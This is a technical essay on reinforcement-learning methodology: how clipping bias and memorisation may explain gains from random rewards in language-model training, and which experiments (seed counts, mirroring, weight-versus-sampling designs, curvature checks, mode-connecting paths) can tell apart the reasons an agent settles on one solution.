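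A random reward makes good and bad answers equally likely to gain probability, so the average policy gradient is zero. Clipping can still create a bias. With a limit of 20% per update, a token with probability 0.1 is no longer pushed up once it reaches 0.12. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its increase. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already does most. Shao and colleagues propose that this amplified Qwen's habit of reasoning in code.

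One objection is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark that Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards make Qwen retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the problems it used for training were not in Qwen's listed training data, but this doesn't rule out Qwen having memorised the test problems.

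*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama. It also found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the Qwen base model's initial accuracy, so some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning may be recovery of accuracy lost to an unfamiliar format. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen gained much less.

Researchers also disagree about what clipping does. *Exploration vs Exploitation* concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how random the policy is, while *Checking the Checkers* describes work that finds the clipping bias too small to matter and attributes the gains to the strength of the model.

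Qwen and Llama differ in both pretraining data and architecture, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model, separated by 5 billion tokens of further training. Both learned from the same stored answers and the same random rewards, and their added LoRA matrices had identical initial weights. Their results still differed. Neither architecture nor luck in which answers earned a reward can explain this, so the difference must come from the checkpoints' own weights.

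### What each experiment holds fixed

The three explanations overlap because an update rule that favours small changes also gives the starting policy more influence. The table shows how well each comparison distinguishes them.

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, rare switches | Pretraining text | Architecture, reward, update rule |
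| *Probe with Participation Trophies* | Starting weights | Architecture, answers, rewards |
| Barzdukas and colleagues, Alice and Bob | Rewarded questions | Starting model, update rule |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, chosen labels | Answers used for fine-tuning | Starting network, supervised method |
| Zhao and colleagues, two model sizes | Size and starting policy | Pretraining text |
| Zhu and colleagues, published models | Training method, data and settings | Model family |

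The first two comparisons are the best evidence that the starting model can decide the outcome. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also ran the only direct test of whether training was permanently stuck. They continued the failed runs, and most recovered.

Closeness to the start is weak evidence of being stuck, because Shenfeld and colleagues' models stayed close and still learned their new tasks.

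## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

No single experiment separates all the explanations, but nine tests can narrow them down. The test that takes the least compute is to compare the agent's return with that of the best known policy. It comes first because its result determines which other tests are worth running. If no known policy earns more, tests 2 to 5 address why training led to this solution rather than another equally good one. If a better policy exists, tests 6 to 8 often take less compute than tests 2 to 5, because they need a handful of runs instead of dozens.

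The table shows what each explanation predicts for an agent that always passes the pillar on the left. In tests 6 to 8, the "better policy" passes it on the right and scores higher on the measure people care about.

| Test | Reward or data favour left | Stuck at a worse solution | Architecture favours left | Optimiser favours one-sidedness | Early chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare with the best known return | No loss | Loss | Either | Either | Usually no loss |
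| 2. Count directions over seeds | Mostly left | Any split | Mostly left | Even split | Even split |
| 3a. Mirror the room, retrain | Mostly right | Split reverses | Mostly left | Even split | Even split |
| 3b. Swap the action outputs, retrain | Mostly left | Split unchanged | Reverses if the bias is in the outputs | Even split | Even split |
| 4. Fix the initial weights, vary the sampling, then the reverse | Left throughout | Either could matter | Mostly left throughout | Even split overall | Side changes with whatever decides it |
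| 5. Cross architectures with optimisers | Left throughout | Loss may change with either | Split changes with architecture | One-sidedness changes with optimiser | Even split throughout |
| 6. Teach the network the better policy | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if the network can't represent it | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 7. Start from the better policy | Training leaves it | Training keeps it | Training keeps it if it fits | Training may leave it | Training keeps it |
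| 8. Look for an improving direction | None | None at a local optimum, one on a plateau | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| 9. Join two solutions by a path | Left end is higher | Dip on every path to the better policy | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

### Start with the return

The best policy found so far can come from a script, a planner or a training run with a luckier seed. The comparison has to use the training reward, including any clipping and discounting, and the same randomness in the agent's actions. The left-passing agent loses 0.08 when the pillar is off centre and nothing when it is centred.

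The best known return may be below the true maximum, so a gap of zero shows only that nobody has found a better policy. If the gap is above zero, training missed a better policy, but the gap alone doesn't show why.

### Nineteen of twenty, or eleven of twenty

Suppose the pillar is centred and someone trains 20 agents, each with fresh initial weights and fresh sampling. All the counts in this example are invented. If 19 of the 20 agents pass on the left, the probability of a split at least this uneven from a fair coin is

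2 · (20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

This rules out pure chance for practical purposes. By the symmetry argument, something in the training setup must differ between left and right, but the count alone doesn't show that it is the architecture. The one agent that went right shows that the network can learn to go right.

If 11 of the 20 agents pass on the left, that is only weak evidence of symmetry. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 82% of the time, but the 95% interval for the true share of agents that go left runs from about 32% to 77%. The count makes an overwhelming preference implausible but is compatible with three in four agents going left. An even split would suggest *spontaneous symmetry breaking*, in which each agent settles on one side although nothing in the training setup favours either. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott,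 Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes this in gridworld agents whose goals were spread evenly over the grid.

Each agent counts as one observation about training, even if it passes left in all 1,000 of its episodes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* follows this rule by treating training seeds as the units of replication, and it also corrects for having run 290 tests. A correction matters here too if someone checks twenty habits and reports the one that looks lopsided, since about one in twenty will pass a 5% test by chance.

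### How many seeds a weak preference needs

Suppose 60% of agents would go left if one could train an unlimited number. To detect this with 80% probability, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the usual approximation gives

n ≈ ((1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the detection probability. An exact calculation gives about 200 seeds. Twenty seeds would detect a 60:40 preference only about 13% of the time, though they are enough for an 80:20 preference. A 55:45 preference needs about 780 seeds, because halving the difference from 50:50 roughly quadruples the number needed.

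Two hundred runs of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, at 40 minutes each, would take about five and a half days on one graphics processor. The same number of runs of the original maze, at 40 hours each, would take eleven months. Researchers without that much computing time can still report the interval, which shows how large a preference is consistent with the data. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this for 50 seeds. Even when all 50 reach the same outcome, its interval for the probability that a new seed will also reach it extends down to 92.9%.

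Comparing average returns requires a different formula. If σ is the standard deviation of the return across seeds and Δ is the difference to detect, each of the two groups needs about

n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for pretrained models, measures a σ of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gain of 5 percentage points then needs 16 seeds per group, 3 points need 44, and 2 points need 99.

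Results from a few runs can look more reliable than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, which produced a narrow interval that was inconsistent with the next 17 runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), two groups of five runs with identical settings had significantly different learning curves. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds in advance.

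### Mirror the room, then swap the actions

If 19 of 20 agents go left, the cause could be in the room or in the learning system. To find out which, an experimenter can train 20 new agents with a short program that flips every picture they receive and swaps their left and right commands. A slippery patch on the right of the room then appears on the left to the agent. If 18 of the new agents pass on the right in the flipped view, the cause is in the room. If 19 again pass on the left in that view, the cause is in the network, the encoding of its inputs and outputs, or the update rule.

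In the second case, the researcher can return to the original room and swap which output of the network means "left". If most agents now go right, the preference follows the output's position, as it would if the program broke ties in favour of the first action listed. If most still go left, the cause is more likely on the input side, which the researcher can test by using a picture size that makes the padding even.

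The agents have to be retrained each time, because an agent that has already learned to go left will probably go left in the mirrored room too, whatever caused the habit. The flip must also be complete, because a program that mirrors the picture but not the horizontal velocity creates a new asymmetry.

Mirroring can also be useful after an even split. Suppose a slippery floor pushes agents to the left while uneven padding pushes them equally hard to the right. The two effects cancel, and 11 of 20 agents go left. In the mirrored room, both push agents to the right, so the split should become very uneven.

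### Did the initial weights or the sampling decide?

If about half the agents trained with different seeds go left, the result fits two explanations. In one, each agent's initial weights slightly favour one side, and training amplifies that preference. In the other, every agent starts with almost no preference, and the first few successful episodes determine which side it prefers. The split can't distinguish between them because changing an ordinary seed changes both the initial weights and the sampling.

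One test that needs little compute is to draw 20 sets of initial weights and train two agents from each, with independent sampling. If the weights determine the outcome, the two agents should match in all 20 pairs. If the weights have no influence, the agents should match in about 10. Partial influence is hard to detect this way. If each set of weights leads 80% of its agents to one of two outcomes, 68% of pairs should match, or about 14 of 20, but a result at least that far from 10 would occur 12% of the time even if the weights had no influence.

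In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied why some agents fail to learn control tasks from images. They compared pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and their first, random experience. Across five tasks, the scores of the two runs were almost uncorrelated, which is evidence against the idea that some initial weights are simply bad.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) seem to have found the opposite in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They removed all randomness from an agent that learned the Atari game Breakout, then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each. When only the initial weights varied, the standard deviation of the final score was 44% of the average, compared with 17% when only the random exploration varied. However, tiny rounding differences on the graphics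 processor alone produced 12%.

Varying only one source of randomness shows whether it can make runs diverge, which almost any source can do in a sensitive system. To test whether that source determines the outcome, an experiment has to hold it fixed while the others vary. With five runs per group, Nagarajan and colleagues also couldn't establish that initial weights mattered more than exploration.

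The two sources can also affect the outcome only in combination. Suppose an agent goes left whenever a random number falls below its current probability of going left. If the number is 0.55, an agent whose probability starts at 0.6 goes left and one whose probability starts at 0.5 goes right. If the number is 0.45, both go left. Fixing the sampling seed while varying the weights therefore doesn't hold the data fixed, because the same seed gives different experience to agents with different weights, and their experiences diverge further as training continues.

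In supervised learning, the effects of initial weights and data order are similarly entangled. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of a language model's loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Each figure is a rough estimate from five models. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that the same initial weights could produce one of the three best image generators with one combination of data order and noise, and one of the three worst with another. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that changing either the initial weights or the data order could shift accuracy on unfamiliar data by more than 90 percentage points without affecting accuracy on familiar data.

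Training an agent with every combination of initial weights and sampling seed is therefore safer than varying one at a time. Ten sets of weights and ten seeds require 100 agents. If the weights alone determine the outcome, agents with the same weights will learn the same thing. If the seed alone determines it, agents with the same seed will. If results vary both among agents with the same weights and among agents with the same seed, the outcome depends on the combination, or on later events that amplify any small difference.

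Researchers could also test *when* in training the agent's side becomes fixed. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied partly trained networks in *The Butterfly Effect*, slightly changed one copy, and then trained both with identical data order and noise. Changing a single weight early in training made the copies diverge, but the same change had much less effect later. These were image and language networks learning from fixed data. For the pillar agent, a researcher could save copies throughout one left-going run and restart training from each with 20 new sampling seeds. If 11 of 20 runs go left from the initial weights and all 20 go left from the copy saved at step 500, sampling before step 500 determined the side.

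### Cross architectures with optimisers

An experiment that changes the architecture and the optimiser separately can miss a preference that needs both. Testing all four combinations with 20 seeds each takes 80 runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under both the ordinary and the natural policy gradient, 19 of 20 agents favour left when the padding is uneven and 10 of 20 do when it is even. Each agent takes its favoured side on 99% of trips with the ordinary gradient and on 65% with the natural gradient. The padding then explains which side agents favour, and the update rule explains how strongly they favour it. A researcher who recorded only the favoured side would miss the second effect.

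A new optimiser often changes the speed of learning too, so step sizes need tuning for each combination. Pascanu and colleagues checked for this by lowering Adam's learning rate. Networks trained with Adam still forgot earlier digits more than networks trained with Shampoo, so a large step size probably did not cause the extra forgetting.

### Teach the network the better policy

When an agent earns less return than a known better policy, researchers can check whether the agent's network can represent that policy. They record the situations s and actions a of the better policy and train the same network to minimise the average of −ln π(a|s). They then measure the network's return. If it matches the better policy's return, the architecture was not what limited the agent.

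Accuracy per action is a poor measure of success on its own. If any mistake ends the attempt, a network that copies each action correctly 99% of the time completes an eight-step route in about 92% of attempts, but a hundred-step route in 37%. Training the network on situations it reaches through its own mistakes can help. The network may also fail to copy the teacher because the supervised training was poor or because the teacher has information the network lacks.

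Success rules out a limit of the architecture, but the architecture may still make one route easier to learn than the other. To test this, researchers can teach the network both routes from equal amounts of data and compare how quickly it learns each.

A further test is to continue reinforcement learning from the copied policy. If the agent keeps this better policy, the policy is stable under training and the original run failed to reach it, possibly because of a local optimum, a plateau or a lack of exploration. If the agent moves away from it, the training reward, the update rule or noisy estimates favour a different policy. In the example with clipped coin rewards, an agent that starts on the right-hand route should switch to the left-hand one, because the clipped reward is higher there.

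This test can fail in two ways. A new critic starts with poor estimates and may ruin a good policy, so it should first train while the policy stays fixed. A nearly deterministic softmax policy changes so slowly during training that it may appear stable even if the reward favours a different policy.

Bjorck and colleagues tried a partial version of the restart by giving new agents the image-processing layers from a successful run. The average return fell from 405 to 364, and the spread between runs stayed almost as large. A lack of good visual features therefore probably wasn't why the failing agents did badly.

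### Look for a way up

Before any compute-intensive search, it helps to check whether the gradient has vanished for a simple reason. In Bjorck and colleagues' failed runs, the agents looked stuck because the network's outputs had become so large that the function limiting each action to between −1 and 1 was almost flat. The most effective single remedy was a small change to the architecture, rescaling the signals entering the last layer to a fixed length, which let most of these agents learn. Combining fixes reduced the average standard deviation across 21 tasks more than threefold.

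If the gradient is close to zero without such a cause, curvature can help distinguish a local optimum from a saddle. The *Hessian* H is the table of all second derivatives of the return. Its *eigenvectors* are perpendicular directions, and each one's *eigenvalue* is the curvature along it. At a smooth local optimum, the gradient is zero and no eigenvalue is positive. A positive eigenvalue means that the return curves upwards along that eigenvector, so the point is not a local optimum.

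The full table is usually too large to compute, since a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. But the product of H with a direction v needs only two gradients, for a small ε:

Hv ≈ (∇R(θ + εv) − ∇R(θ − εv)) / 2ε.

The *Lanczos method* uses repeated products of this kind to find the largest and smallest eigenvalues. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) applied it to PPO and SAC on twelve control tasks, estimating PPO's Hessian from a million recorded actions. A few directions had large curvature and the rest had almost none. *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) measures curvature only in the space spanned by the current and recent gradients. This takes little enough compute to use during training, but it can miss an escape direction that no recent gradient pointed along.

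There are several ways to misread the result:

- **Wrong end of the spectrum:** if R = 0.35 − x² + 0.01y², the eigenvalues are −2 and 0.02. A search for the strongest curvature finds −2 and suggests a peak, although the return rises along y.
- **Values near zero:** the sign of a tiny eigenvalue may be noise, and a real one may lead nowhere useful. In *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO's loss curved slightly downwards in some direction throughout training, so this is no sign of a special obstacle.
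- **Distance:** curvature describes only the immediate surroundings. Alain (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, found that it predicted the loss well where the surface curved upwards but badly where it curved downwards, which is where a loss-minimising network would escape.
- **Wrong surface:** these studies measure the training loss, which for a policy usually depends on a fixed batch of data and a fixed critic.

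The room with two right turns shows why the choice of surface matters. Its return is 0.35(1 − p) + 0.43pq, and the agent starts at p = 0 and q = 0.5. If both probabilities rise by t, the return becomes 0.35 − 0.135t + 0.43t², which falls at first but passes its starting value at t ≈ 0.31. PPO's surrogate leaves out the second turn because the old policy never reached it, so the surrogate lacks the t² term and falls steadily as 0.35 − 0.135t.

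Any promising direction needs to be tested by moving the weights along it and measuring the return on new episodes. Finding no increase in return is only weak evidence of a local optimum, even after trying many directions, training for longer and using larger batches.

### Join two solutions by a path

A straight line between two networks can cross a valley that a curved path avoids. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of a left-going agent and its mirror image, one possible curve is

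φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and θ_M is a set of weights that bends the curve. The researcher repeatedly picks a random t, measures the gradient of the return at φ(t), and shifts θ_M to raise the return there. The dip is the lower of the two end returns minus the lowest return on the path. Matching up the hidden units of the two networks first, as *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) does, makes a good path easier to find.

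Such paths are common in supervised learning. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) found them between image classifiers trained with different optimisers, batch sizes and initial weights. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) searched ten times for a path between networks that had learned modular addition, and accuracy stayed above 99.85% throughout. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that the networks along a path make different predictions on new data, so they are not all copies of one solution. A path without a dip therefore doesn't mean that the architecture or optimiser favours both ends equally.

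For tabular policies, the weighted mixture of Zeng and colleagues avoids the search:

π_α(a|s) = [α μ₁(s) π₁(a|s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s) π₂(a|s)] / [α μ₁(s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s)].

Here μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) are how often each policy visits situation s. The path doesn't depend on the reward, so the same path works if the reward changes. A researcher could use supervised learning to fit a neural network to a series of these mixtures and measure the return between successive fits.

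Noise can create a false dip. If the return is constant along the path but each of 50 measurements has a standard error of 0.01, the lowest measurement will typically be about 0.02 below the true return. Measuring the return at that point again with new episodes would correct this. Failing to find a path is weak evidence that none exists, because the curve may have been too simple or the search too short.

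The dip also depends on how the agent represents its actions. An agent that chooses left or right with some probability can shift smoothly from always left to always right, and every policy in between still reaches the goal. If the agent instead outputs a steering angle without noise, its route shifts gradually as its weights do, and the route can't move from one side of the pillar to the other without touching it. Every path through weight space between the two policies, straight or curved, therefore includes a policy that fails, even though neither solution is worse than the other.
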